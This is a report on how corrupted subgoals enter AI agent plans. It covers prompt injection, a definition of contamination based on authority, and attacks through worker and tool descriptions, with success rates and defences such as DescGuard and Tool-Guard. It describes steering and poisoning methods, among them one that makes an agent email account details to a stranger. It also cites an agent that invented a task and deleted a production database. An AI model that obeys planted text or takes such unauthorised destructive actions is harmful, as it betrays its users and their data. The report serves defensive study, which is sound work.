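# Corrupted subgoals in AI agents: how they spread through a plan, cause harm, and can be contained

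## Plans, subgoals and the text an agent reads

In this report, an AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as search, files, email or payments. A person states a goal, and the agent splits it into subgoals, or intermediate aims, works through them and reports back. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) lists software coding, web automation and personal assistance among the jobs that agents already do.

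While working on a task, an agent reads a lot of text that its user did not write, such as web pages, emails, invoices and the output of other programs. Some of this text can change what the agent sets out to do. If it changes a subgoal, later steps build on the altered subgoal, and each can look reasonable to someone who checks only that step. Understanding how this can happen requires knowing how text reaches the model and how an agent makes and revises a plan.

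### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the central cycle of Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent for the user's own computer. The software around the model first assembles a prompt, which is the whole text that the model receives: general instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the computer and the user's request. The model then generates a response. If the response is a message to the user, the turn ends. If it is a tool request, such as a command to list the files in a folder, the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model produces a message for the user.

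Each new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one, so at every step the agent rereads everything it has read and written so far. But every model has a limit on how much text it can handle at once (its context window). When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items. That shorter history is one kind of memory, meaning any store that carries information from earlier steps to later ones. Some agents also have memory that persists from one task to the next. A sentence in a tool's output at step three can therefore still influence step forty, either word for word or through a condensed version.

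### Instructions and data in one stream

Codex gives every item in the prompt a role that indicates its priority (from highest to lowest, system, developer, user or assistant). Many agents have a further role for tool output, which the model should use as information and never obey. But the roles are only labels inside the text, and nothing in the architecture keeps instructions apart from outside data. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that both go into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments a model operates on, and that the same layers of the model process all of them.

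Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in an agent's input so that the agent treats it as an instruction from someone entitled to give one. In direct prompt injection, the person using the system types the text, usually to get round the developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the conversation and plants the text somewhere the agent will read it, such as an email or a public web page that a search may retrieve. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form when most researchers assumed that the attacker was the user, and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing chatbot and other systems. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where one candidate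 has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it.

An injection can be present without succeeding, because the scoring model may read the hidden line and ignore it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes an injection's presence from its success, since detecting planted instructions does not show whether they controlled the response.

Computer security has dealt with this kind of fault before. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) traces it back to telephone networks that sent control tones down the same line as the caller's voice, so callers could forge them. The industry fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form ran as a database command. The fix was the parameterised query, which sets the structure of the command before any outside text goes in. David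 C thinks the comparison with SQL is dangerous because it invites developers to expect a similar fix. A database engine treats commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. The disagreement is mostly about emphasis, since *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* also grants that natural language has no grammar that would separate commands from values, and concludes that developers must enforce the separation outside the model.

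In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity) on identical passages wrapped in different role labels, so that a probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. Style affected the results more than the labels did. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as its reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as user text. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes showed the least confusion about roles and 70% where they showed the most. That is a correlation, but a separate test supports a causal reading.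 When the researchers reworded attack texts to remove the imitated style while keeping the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that attacks cannot be perfectly prevented in any model that represents instructions and data in the same way and does not enforce a separation between them. Even if the proof holds, it does not estimate how often attacks succeed or rule out protections outside the model.

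### One step at a time, or a plan first

How much a piece of planted text can change depends on when the agent decides what to do. The simplest design decides one step at a time. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave it its standard form, a cycle of thought, action and observation. At step *t* the agent chooses an action *a*<sub>t</sub> on the basis of its context

*c*<sub>t</sub> = (*o*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o*<sub>t−1</sub>, *a*<sub>t−1</sub>, *o*<sub>t</sub>),

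where each *o* is an observation, such as a search result, and each earlier *a* is an action already taken. A thought is text that the model writes for itself. It alters nothing in the outside world, but it joins the context and so shapes later choices. Any plan exists only in these thoughts, and the model can revise it after every observation. Even without an attacker this makes the agent sensitive to what it reads. In a sample of failed question-answering runs, Yao and colleagues attributed 23% to searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering. Their model is long obsolete, but the dependence on past observations belongs to the design.

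The alternative is to write the plan first. A planner, which may be a separate model or the same one in a different role, turns the request into a list of subgoals. Workers, often called executors, carry them out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares the two designs. Choosing step by step suits unfamiliar tasks, but the agent lacks foresight, can get stuck in loops and must reprocess its whole history at every call. Planning first costs less and lets independent steps run in parallel, but one early failure can invalidate the rest of the plan. Many systems combine the two by planning the subgoals first, then choosing the steps within each subgoal one at a time.

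Larger systems add an orchestrator, a component that hands out subgoals, passes results along and calls for a new plan when a step fails. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft system whose orchestrator is also the planner, with workers for web browsing, files, writing code and running it. The orchestrator begins with a "task ledger", a short-term memory holding known facts, facts to look up, facts to work out and educated guesses. It then writes a plan in ordinary prose and assigns each step to a worker. In every round it checks whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself and whether there is progress, and decides which worker should act next and with what instruction. When its count of stalled rounds passes two, it updates the ledger with what it has learned and rewrites the plan, and all the workers clear their contexts and start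 again.

Replanning means rewriting the remaining subgoals during execution. Most agents built for long tasks need it because nobody can know every step in advance. In the system model in *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026), replanning keeps the finished subgoals and their outputs but may replace all the pending ones with a new sequence of any length and with different workers. Some designs involve the user in this process. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the orchestrator returns to its planning mode when it needs a new plan and asks the user to approve the result. A planner can write its first plan before the agent has opened any documents, but by the time it replans, the agent has usually read many, and their contents may influence the new plan.

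A written plan also does not bind the model that carries it out. Fourney and colleagues call theirs a "hint". *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely agents follow such plans. It had three models write plans, passed each plan to an ordinary step-by-step executor, and checked whether the actions completed the declared steps in order, with extra actions allowed in between. On three of the four benchmarks, only 12% to 45% of runs did so, depending on the model and the benchmark. (The abstract puts the lower end at 22%, but the full results have one model at 12.1% on software repair.) On the fourth, a set of web tasks, the figure was 42% to 68%. Agents followed long plans least often. On another web benchmark, one model followed 73% of its shortest plans but only 6% of those with more than ten steps. All three models were fairly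 small or economical, and stronger ones may follow their plans more closely. Still, an agent can drift from its declared subgoals even without an attacker, so the written plan is an imperfect guide to what the agent will do.

### The parts of a plan

Systems write their plans in such different ways that comparing them takes a common notation. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes*, a study of attacks on planners, represent a plan π as four parts:

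π = (*S*, *E*, *g*, *U*).

*S* is the set of subgoals. *E* ⊆ *S* × *S* is the set of dependencies among them, each written as an ordered pair of subgoals. If (1, 3) is in *E*, then subgoal 3 has to wait for subgoal 1, normally because it uses the result. The function *g*: *S* → *A* assigns each subgoal to exactly one worker in the set *A*. *U* contains the instructions, with one entry *u*<sub>s</sub> for each subgoal *s*. Each entry covers what the worker should achieve, how to do it, what background it needs and what it should hand back.

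This division is a tool for analysis. A real planner may write a paragraph of prose without separating the four parts, but that paragraph still determines the subgoals, their order, who takes each one and on what instructions. Two plans can have the same *S* but differ in the other three parts.

### A month's invoices

In the running example, a user in a company's accounts office asks an agent to pay last month's matching invoices. An invoice matches if it agrees with a purchase order, which is the company's record of what it ordered and at what price. The planner writes seven subgoals and divides them among three workers: one handles documents, one manages supplier records and one makes payments.

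| | Subgoal (*S*) | Waits for (*E*) | Worker (*g*) | Instructions, in brief (*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read invoices | – | Documents | Extract supplier, order number and amount from each of last month's invoices |
| 2 | Fetch purchase orders | – | Documents | Get the corresponding month's orders from the purchasing system |
| 3 | Match them | 1, 2 | Documents | List the invoices that agree with an order |
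| 4 | Confirm suppliers' bank details | – | Supplier records | Check the account of each active supplier, through contacts the company already has on file |
| 5 | Pay | 3, 4 | Payments | Pay each matched invoice once, to the confirmed account |
| 6 | Update the supplier register | 4 | Supplier records | Enter the confirmed details and the date of the check |
| 7 | Report | 5, 6 | Documents | Tell the user what the agent paid and which entries it changed |

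Written out, *E* = {(1, 3), (2, 3), (3, 5), (4, 5), (4, 6), (5, 7), (6, 7)}. Subgoals 1, 2 and 4 depend on nothing and can run at the same time. Payment (subgoal 5) needs the list of what to pay from subgoal 3 and the account to pay it into from subgoal 4. The register update (subgoal 6) uses the confirmed bank details but does not wait for the payments. If the purchasing system is down when the agent reaches subgoal 2, the orchestrator can replan. It can keep the invoices already read and look for the orders elsewhere, perhaps in an archive.

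Suppliers wrote the invoices, so subgoal 1 brings outside text into the task at the start. The register, at the end of the task, is a form of memory because next month's run will read whatever this month's run left there.

The user asked only for the matching invoices to be paid. The planner added the other subgoals, and the user would surely accept all of them, because the job can hardly be done properly without reading the invoices or checking where the money goes. An agent that could take only the steps its user spelled out would be of little use in an accounts office. So a subgoal's absence from the request does not show that anything is wrong with it. What happens when one of these subgoals is not really the user's?

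## What makes a subgoal contaminated

Only some of the plan changes caused by what an agent reads are a problem, and a definition of a contaminated subgoal has to separate those from the rest. It is a problem if the agent drops subgoal 4, the check on the supplier's bank details, because a note on one of the invoices claims that the company verified them last week. It is not a problem if the agent reads that the purchasing system is down and looks for the orders in an archive instead.

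### The counterfactual test

By the simplest definition, a subgoal is contaminated if it would have been different without the untrusted text in the agent's input, meaning text from anyone other than the people the agent works for. Let π(*x*) be the plan the agent makes after reading an input *x*, and let π(*x*<sub>0</sub>) be the plan it would make in the same situation after reading *x*<sub>0</sub>, a copy of *x* without the untrusted text. The subgoal is contaminated if the two plans differ at that subgoal.

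Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs on the same input can also produce different plans. The test is therefore whether the note makes the agent much more likely to drop the check. *x*<sub>0</sub> should be the same invoice without the note, because removing the whole invoice also removes a payment, and that change doesn't show what effect the note had.

Under this test, an injection does not always count as contamination. An invoice might contain a line telling the agent to pay it, but if the invoice matches an order, the agent would have paid it anyway, so the line contaminated nothing. The test can also miss contamination. If two invoices carry the same false note, removing either one leaves the plan unchanged, even though together they led the agent to drop a check. Testers therefore have to remove suspect inputs in groups as well as one at a time.

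A worse fault is that the test rejects the archive search. The agent searched the archive only because of an error message from the purchasing system, but an agent that ignored the message would fail. Good plans change when a file turns out to be missing. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) tested a similarly broad rule, which rejects plans that pass data from untrusted sources into actions requiring trusted data. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing agents, the rule cut the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%, mainly because many ordinary tasks depend on outside data. Their rule covers the data in a plan as well as its steps, but a ban on all outside influence over subgoals would have the same problem.

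### Adding authority

The two changes to the invoice plan differ in who had the right to make them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) uses a "principal hierarchy" to rank the parties whose instructions an agent should follow. The developer comes first, then the operator (the organisation that deploys the agent), the user, and last the environment, which includes documents and tool outputs. When instructions conflict, the agent should follow the higher-ranked party. Chu calls the failure to enforce this order "principal trust inversion" and traces every tool-level attack in the survey back to that failure. This finding rests on one person's reading, since Chu sorted the papers alone.

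A ranking does not settle the invoice case, however, because the error message that prompted the archive search also came from the environment, at the bottom of the hierarchy. A source's authority has to depend on the question. The user may decide what the agent pays. The purchasing system is a proper source of information about which orders it holds and whether it is working. A supplier may state how much it believes it is owed, but may not decide whether the company checks bank details.

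So a subgoal is contaminated if a source with no authority over it decided its presence, absence, order, assignment or wording. In symbols, a subgoal *s* is contaminated if there is a source *k* and a feature *f* of *s* such that

*D*(*k*, *f*, *s*) and not *A*(*k*, *f*, *s*).

*D*, the counterfactual test, means that *f* would probably have been different without *k*'s input. *A* means that *k* had authority over *f*. A source can have authority directly, as the user does, or indirectly, when it reports a fact on which it is a proper source and the change follows from that fact and the user's goal. The archive search meets *A* through indirect authority. To cover removals, *s* can be any subgoal in either π(*x*) or π(*x*<sub>0</sub>).

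The note about verified bank details is a false claim with no instruction in it, so a filter that looked only for commands would let it through. It is contaminating because the supplier has no standing to say whether the company did its own check. Content also has only the authority of whoever wrote it, whatever channel it arrives by. If an attacker edits a record in the purchasing system, the edit has only the attacker's authority.

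### Additions, removals and reorderings

An added subgoal is the clearest case. For example, text planted in an invoice leads the agent to add a subgoal of emailing the supplier register to an outside address, so *S* grows from seven members to eight. A removal is harder to notice because every remaining subgoal is the user's own. If the agent drops subgoal 4, a reviewer sees six sensible steps and has to know there should be a seventh.

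*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes two ways of removing safeguards. The first exploits reflection, in which an agent revises its work after reading a critique of it. A malicious critique that faults a plan for being too cautious can lead the agent to remove its safety constraints. In the second, an attacker fills the conversation with harmless talk, which need not mention the plan, until the safety instructions at the start no longer fit in the context window.

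Reordering leaves *S* complete. If planted text removes the pair (4, 5) from *E*, the agent no longer has to finish the bank check before it pays. It still carries out all seven subgoals and can truthfully report that it checked every account, even if it did so after sending the money.

Reassigning a subgoal can have much the same effect. If subgoal 4 goes to the documents worker, which has only the invoices, the check compares the attacker's account number with itself. Rewording a subgoal can also cause this kind of failure. If the instruction to confirm accounts through contacts already on file becomes "through the contact on the invoice", the agent asks the attacker for confirmation and gets it. In both cases, the payment subgoal is still worded as the planner wrote it, but it does harm because it receives a wrong account number from subgoal 4.

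### Neighbouring faults

A planner can also omit the bank check through its own error. The resulting plan and loss may be identical to those caused by contamination. Contamination depends on how the plan was produced, so a reviewer cannot establish it from the plan alone. Comparing the plan with the user's goal might reveal the missing check in either case, but the reviewer would need a record of the run to tell which fault caused it.

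Planted text may make an agent misuse a tool once without changing its plan, for example by sending a single email while it reads invoices. A contaminated subgoal lasts longer, because later steps continue to serve it. The two are harder to tell apart in agents that decide one step at a time, because their plans exist only in passing thoughts. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, a presentation on the work of the software-security organisation OWASP, gives an example of both. A tool accepts a request to clean up old items and provide a summary. Crafted input leads the agent to treat valid records as old and delete them, then send the summary and the affected data to an outsider. The deletion is a bad tool call made for a legitimate subgoal, while sending the data out is a new aim.

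In a poisoned-value attack, the plan stays as the user intended but contains false data. Girrens and Wang distinguish planning integrity from execution integrity. In their example, a user has an agent fetch an invoice on Monday and asks it on Tuesday to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The invoice contains both a malicious instruction and an attacker's account number. The instruction can change the plan if the planner reads it. The account number alone can misdirect the payment, even if the plan is correct. The distinction is harder to draw when a plan contains a branch, such as asking a manager to approve any payment above a certain amount. A false amount then determines which subgoals run, but it is still a poisoned value because the planner wrote both branches in advance.

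Sometimes the attacker is the user. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats, describes an attacker who spreads requests over several sessions so that the agent never recognises an attempt to gain administrator access. When a malicious user splits a harmful task into innocent parts, each part is a subgoal that the user was entitled to set, and the harm comes from combining them. This is misuse of the agent, and tracing each subgoal to its source would lead back to an authorised person. The case is different if one of the parts requires a right that the user lacks, because the user was not entitled to set that subgoal.

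"Drift" is a confusing word because people use it for two things. In OWASP's "gradual plan injection", an attacker adds subtle subgoals one after another until the agent moves away from its original objective. Each of those is a contaminated subgoal with an identifiable source. Chu uses the word for a change with no discrete payload, which builds up through long exposure to a biased environment. No single input caused the change, so there is no particular subgoal to call contaminated, even if the agent ends up in the same place. Some runs fall between these two cases, with many small pieces of untrusted text each shifting the plan slightly. Testing the inputs as a group can show that together they changed a subgoal, but not which of them were responsible.

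Finally, an agent can invent a harmful subgoal by itself. Sotiropoulos cites an incident at Replit, an online programming platform, where an agent made up a maintenance task and ran a command that deleted a production database. The agent had no authority to do that, but nobody else gave it the aim. The definition counts only inputs as sources of contamination, so it excludes subgoals that come from the model's own planning. OWASP's catalogue does not make this distinction consistently. Its summary table describes "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors" as arising without direct malicious input, but its longer entry for the same threat includes attackers who use prompt injection.

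### Hard cases

A user downloads some software and tells an agent to follow the README, the text file that explains how to install it. The file's hostile author has included a step that copies the user's passwords to a remote server. Chu's hierarchy does not help much, since it settles conflicts between instructions and the user has told the agent to follow the file. But the user gave the author authority only for the purpose of installing the software. The author may choose which packages the agent installs and in what order. Copying passwords has nothing to do with installation, so that subgoal is contaminated. A step that switches off a security check is harder to classify, because some genuine installations require it.

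A planner normally reads the names and descriptions of the available tools before choosing among them, and Girrens and Wang point out that malicious descriptions can bias the choice before the agent has run anything. Yu and colleagues studied attacks on planners made through workers' descriptions of themselves. A description can also bias the choice without containing anything false. Suppose a payments tool's author writes, accurately, that it is fast and handles invoices, but phrases this so insistently that the planner picks it over a better tool. The plain counterfactual test is of little use here because every description is supposed to influence the choice. A narrower test would replace the description with a neutral one containing the same facts. If the planner then picks another tool, the phrasing decided the assignment. The assignment would be contaminated even though the description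 was accurate, because the author has authority to describe the tool but not to choose it for the user.

A subgoal that was right when the agent stored it can become outdated without being contaminated. Last spring, while a supplier was changing banks, the finance manager told the agent to pay it through a temporary account until further notice. The account has since closed, but nobody cancelled the instruction. Following it now would be an ordinary mistake, because the manager had the authority to give it and no one tampered with it. If she had authorised the account only for April, a payment subgoal in May that relied on it would be contaminated, because her authorisation had expired. In memory, either instruction can look just like one an attacker planted. Chu observes that a planted entry appears as a normal write in one session and a normal read in another, and neither session contains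 evidence of both. Telling these cases apart requires knowing who gave the instruction, when, and how long it was meant to apply.

Two users can also have different authority over the same agent. A clerk may approve payments, while only the finance manager may change a supplier's bank details. If the clerk tells their shared agent to change those details and it adds a subgoal to do so, that subgoal is contaminated even though a legitimate user asked for it. OWASP treats this kind of situation as a "confused deputy" problem, in which a program has more privileges than the person giving it orders. The person responsible need not be present when the harm occurs. In another OWASP scenario, someone writes false refund policies into memory that several customer-service agents share, and the other agents then apply them. This is another reason to define authority question by question, since a ranking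 with a single level for "user" cannot distinguish the clerk from the manager.

### What the surveys and OWASP call it

"Contaminated subgoal" is not an established term, and existing lists of agent risks divide the subject differently. The best known is OWASP's list of ten risks for agentic applications, released in December 2025 and developed with more than 100 experts and practitioners (OWASP, 2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) pairs most of the ten categories with incidents. For "Agent Goal Hijack" it cites EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot. In the variant that Sotiropoulos presents, a user asks for a summary of an email thread, and text hidden in the thread leads the agent to collect earlier emails and attachments and send them out.

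| Name | Source | What it covers | Relation to contaminated subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Goal Hijack | Sotiropoulos and colleagues | Someone steers the agent towards their own objectives | Closest match on the list; also covers replacement of the whole goal |
| Memory & Context Poisoning | Sotiropoulos and colleagues | Hostile or false content in memory changes later behaviour | Overlaps when the content changes a plan; also covers poisoned values |
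| Rogue Agents | Sotiropoulos and colleagues | Agents that depart from their purpose, compromised or not | Overlaps only where an outside source supplied the aim |
| Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation | OWASP | Attackers alter planning, reasoning or self-evaluation | Names planted subgoals explicitly; also covers endless self-analysis that only paralyses the agent |
| Planning hijacking | Chu | Interference with the agent's live reasoning and plan | Close match, but tool-output injection and memory poisoning appear under other layers |
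| Loss of planning integrity | Girrens and Wang | The plan deviates from the user's task | Close match; a "delayed planning attack" works through stored text |

Su and colleagues have no single category for contaminated subgoals. Their table of threats mentions hijacked planning, injected goals, planning errors and self-generated goals in different rows, and it includes faults both with and without an outside source.

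One incident can belong to several of these categories. Suppose planted text from an invoice ends up in the supplier register, next month's planner reads it and drops the bank check, and the agent pays a fraudster. This is memory poisoning because the text reached the planner through stored data, goal hijack because it changed the plan, and tool misuse because the agent then made the payment. If a person approved the payment because the agent reported that everything was in order, it is also "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". Sotiropoulos illustrates that last category with a nearly identical case, in which a finance operator approves a supplier payment after a poisoned memory entry has corrupted the check.

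Chu criticises lists organised by type of attack because two incidents with the same label can need different defences. For example, the survey assigns one attack to the ecosystem of third-party components and another to the handling of tools, although both share a category in OWASP's separate list for language models. Chu's layers help a developer decide where to put a control, but they also split contaminated subgoals according to whether the text arrived through a tool, a memory or another agent. In each case, someone reviewing a plan still has to ask who decided that the step should be there.

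### When nobody has said who decides

The most serious difficulty for any definition based on authority is that users rarely specify who has authority over what in ordinary requests. The user who asked for the matching invoices to be paid never mentioned bank details. Suppose a genuine supplier has moved to a new bank and prints the new account number on its invoice, with a request to update the register. It is unclear whether the supplier is reporting a fact about itself, on which it is surely a proper source, or deciding where the company's money goes. Chu concedes that deployed systems often leave the hierarchy under-specified. A critic could add that if people fill the gaps only after something has gone wrong, "contaminated" means little more than "influenced in a way that turned out badly".

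Many cases are clear even when nobody has specified permissions. For example, no reasonable reading of the request lets a supplier cancel the bank check or choose whom the agent calls to carry it out. In other cases, the definition cannot supply the missing permissions, but it does show that an operator has to specify in advance which sources may settle which parts of a plan. An accounts office could decide that the agent may take a proposed new account from an invoice, but that only a contact already on file may confirm it and only the finance manager may waive the check. With those rules, two people looking at the same run should mostly agree on which subgoals are contaminated.

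Some requests will still fall outside the rules, so *A* needs a third value, "unspecified", alongside yes and no. In an unspecified case, the agent should ask someone who does have authority, even though this interrupts them. Experimenters seldom face this problem because they decide what is authorised when they set up the test. Girrens and Wang, for instance, assume that the user's request is trusted and authorised and that the deployer has configured the policies correctly. They can then count successful attacks, but those counts provide little information about requests where the user and the supplier could honestly disagree over who decides.

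## Where corrupted subgoals enter a plan

An attacker can introduce a corrupted subgoal at four points: before any task exists, while the planner writes the plan, while the plan is stored, and when the agent revises it. Attacking before a task exists requires the least access to the user's affairs, but the attacker must write the planted text without knowing what the user will ask for.

### Before the task: worker descriptions

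A planner divides a job among its workers according to what each can do, so its prompt includes a description of each one. If a worker comes from a marketplace, its provider writes that description. Yu and colleagues treat the plan as a function, π = *p*(*x*, *D*), of the user's request *x* and the set of descriptions *D*. If an attacker changes one description, *D* becomes *D*′, and the same request can produce a different plan, π′ = *p*(*x*, *D*′).

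The attacker only needs to control the wording of one worker's description. They can publish a new worker, or copy an existing one and republish it with the same code and extra text in the description. Google and Amazon review the agents they distribute, but the reviews cover the software and its compliance, and no rule excludes descriptions that advertise broad coverage or high reliability. Once a system has registered the worker, its description is in the prompt for every plan the planner writes.

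To measure the effect, Yu and colleagues built a system with one planner and seven workers, all running on DeepSeek-V3.2. They tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step questions that call for resources such as web searches, spreadsheets and images. They changed only the database worker's description. They kept its accurate account of the worker's abilities and added text designed to steer the planner. Eight versions of that text targeted different parts of the plan tuple (*S*, *E*, *g*, *U*). With the original description, the system solved 84.31% of the tasks.

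| Part of the plan | Effect on the planner | Tasks solved | Tokens used | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *S* | Splits work into many small subgoals (6.3 per task instead of 2) | 68.63% | +3% | +112% |
| *S*, *E* | Merges everything into one subgoal | 72.55% | −32% | −29% |
| *S*, *E* | Adds checking steps and makes later steps wait for them | 56.86% | +112% | +96% |
| *g* | Gives one worker jobs it is not suited to | 72.55% | −1% | −4% |
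| *g* | Avoids the web worker | 37.25% | −87% | −42% |
| *U* | Demands exhaustive work | 66.67% | +35% | +39% |
| *U* | Stops asking for results that later steps need | 72.55% | −4% | −2% |
| *U* | Commits to an interpretation before seeing evidence | 74.51% | −15% | −2% |

In the worst case, the share of plans that used the web worker fell from 60% to 4%, and task success fell from 84.31% to 37.25%, consistent with a drop from 43 to 19 successes out of 51 tasks. The system also used far fewer tokens, apparently because it skipped needed research. One task was to find how many more layers one well-known neural network has than another. In the normal plan, the web worker looks up both numbers. In the altered plan, a general reasoning worker gets the whole question and has to answer from what the model learned in training. The smaller drops in the table are less reliable, because a fall from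 84.31% to 74.51% amounts to five tasks and language models vary from run to run.

An altered worker can corrupt a plan that never uses it. In the layer-counting example, the database worker appears in none of the altered plans that Yu and colleagues print. Its description leads the planner to produce a bad plan, which unaltered workers then carry out. Running a suspicious worker in a sealed environment, or limiting what it may do, doesn't prevent this, because the planner still reads its description. In the accounts office, the company might install a worker that converts currencies, with a description that casts doubt on the worker for supplier records. Even in a month when every invoice is in pounds and the currency worker isn't needed, the planner could then move the bank check (subgoal 4) to the documents worker, which has only the invoices to check against.

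The harms in this study are failure and cost. None of the eight versions replaces the user's aim or calls for a dangerous action, so the results do not show that anyone can steal money this way. Dropping the bank-check step from a plan would make theft easier, but Yu and colleagues did not test that.

Yu and colleagues tested the steering on six planner models, including GPT-5, using three of the eight versions. Every planner's plans moved in the intended direction, by varying amounts. They didn't measure how many tasks the system then solved in this comparison, but they did on OWL, a different multi-agent system, where discouraging use of the web worker cut the success rate from 68.63% to 46%.

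Such a description might not stand out in a marketplace. Yu and colleagues sampled 32,000 descriptions from OpenAI's GPT Store, Coze and Baidu's Wenxin and had a language model check what each contained. They argue that a planner needs four things: what the worker does, what input it takes, what it returns and what limits apply to its use. About 90% or more of the descriptions omitted the input, and at least 94.61% on every platform omitted the limits. Between 23% (GPT Store) and 36% (Coze) had content outside all four categories, such as unlimited claims of ability or remarks addressed to a planner. Most of these texts are advertisements to human shoppers, so the survey shows only that steering text would appear among many harmless descriptions that also contain extra content. It doesn't estimate how many descriptions are malicious.

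### Filtering the descriptions

DescGuard, a filter by Yu and colleagues, rewrites every third-party description when the system registers the worker, before any planner reads it. It does not try to detect bad intent, because an altered description may contain no false statement about the worker. Simple rules first remove invisible characters and leftover markup. A language model then tones down emphasis, such as capitals and insistent wording. Next, a model keeps only text that fits the four categories and describes the worker itself, and discards anything about how to plan or what other workers should do. The last stage restates the remainder as plain facts about that worker and drops unlimited claims. A separate model checks each of the three rewriting stages, and text that keeps failing these checks never reaches the planner. In effect, the filter applies the authority test from the previous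 section to the worker's provider.

Yu and colleagues tested DescGuard on three of the eight versions. Task success recovered from 37.25% to 84.31% for the version that discouraged using the web worker. It rose from 68.63% to 86.27% for the version that split tasks too finely, and from 66.67% to 82.35% for the one that demanded exhaustive work. Filtering an honest description led to one fewer completed task, assuming 51 in all. In the exhaustive-work version, the share of subgoals with excessive demands fell from 54% to 48%, still above the normal 40%.

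DescGuard does not check whether a description is true. If a provider falsely claims that its worker can read scanned invoices, the claim passes because it is about the provider's own worker and in the right category. The filter also consists largely of language models reading untrusted text, so an attacker who obtains the code could write a description to fool them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call the filter a best-effort mitigation. It still seems worth having because it runs once per worker and requires no change to the planner.

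### Before the task: tool descriptions

The planner also reads tool descriptions. The attack on these goes further than the one on worker descriptions because it makes the agent act for the attacker.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Act*, studied what they call cross-tool description poisoning, in which the description of one tool leads the agent to misuse another. In their example, a user wants to transfer money between two accounts. The poisoned description of a backup tool, which the task doesn't require, leads the planner to email the account details to a stranger with the ordinary email tool before making the transfer. This adds a subgoal to *S* and a dependency to *E* that puts the email before the transfer.

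The attacker needs to control the descriptions of some minor tools, which attract little scrutiny. One way is to run a server that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Shi and colleagues tested the attack on the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, with aims such as sending money to the attacker or forwarding emails. They poisoned the least-used tools, but many of them, for example 5 of the 11 in the banking tasks and 12 of the 24 in the travel tasks. An attacker who controlled a single tool would probably succeed less often. With GPT-4o-mini as the planner and no defence, the attack succeeded in 10.31% of tasks. When they poisoned four of the most-used tools and added a decoy with a name close to the target's, the success rate rose to 19.59%.

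The larger GPT-4o was more vulnerable than GPT-4o-mini, which Shi and colleagues attribute to its better understanding of the planted text. They tested five existing defences on GPT-4o, and a fair proportion of attacks got through all five. The agents still completed most of the users' own tasks, so someone who checked only whether the task was done would have noticed nothing wrong.

Their own defence, Tool-Guard, uses isolated planning, which keeps the tools in two lists. At each step the planner chooses a next action twice, seeing only one list each time. All the tools start in one list. Before a tool runs, a language model checks whether the call makes sense as a next step towards the user's request, and whether its details, such as the recipient of a payment, come from the request or from earlier results. Neither check includes the tool descriptions, so poisoned text in a description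 cannot reach the checker directly. If a call fails, Tool-Guard moves that tool to the other list and the planner tries again.

Suppose a poisoned backup tool has led the planner to call the email tool. The call fails the checks, and the email tool moves to the second list. The planner then considers sending email without seeing the backup tool's description, and the email tool remains available for any message the user wants to send. The separation can break down if the backup tool later fails a check, because it would then join the email tool in the second list, but the two checks would still apply.

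Tool-Guard reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 10.31% to zero, and the average rate stayed below 2% over five repeated runs on three models. Shi and colleagues also used automated search to rewrite the poisoned descriptions to get past the checks. The more effective of two search methods raised the attack success rate to 15.45% without the defence and 2.06% with it.

When the isolated planning was removed and only the checks remained, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded just as rarely, at 2.06%, but the agent completed only 26.80% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 58.76% with isolated planning. So the checks stop the attack, and the isolation helps the agent complete its tasks despite it. Even with Tool-Guard running, attacks reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's task completion from 62% to 38%. The defence also used about 1.5 times as many tokens and took 3.7 times as long. All the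 models in these tests are at least a generation old, so the attack rates may not carry over to current ones.

### While the planner writes the plan

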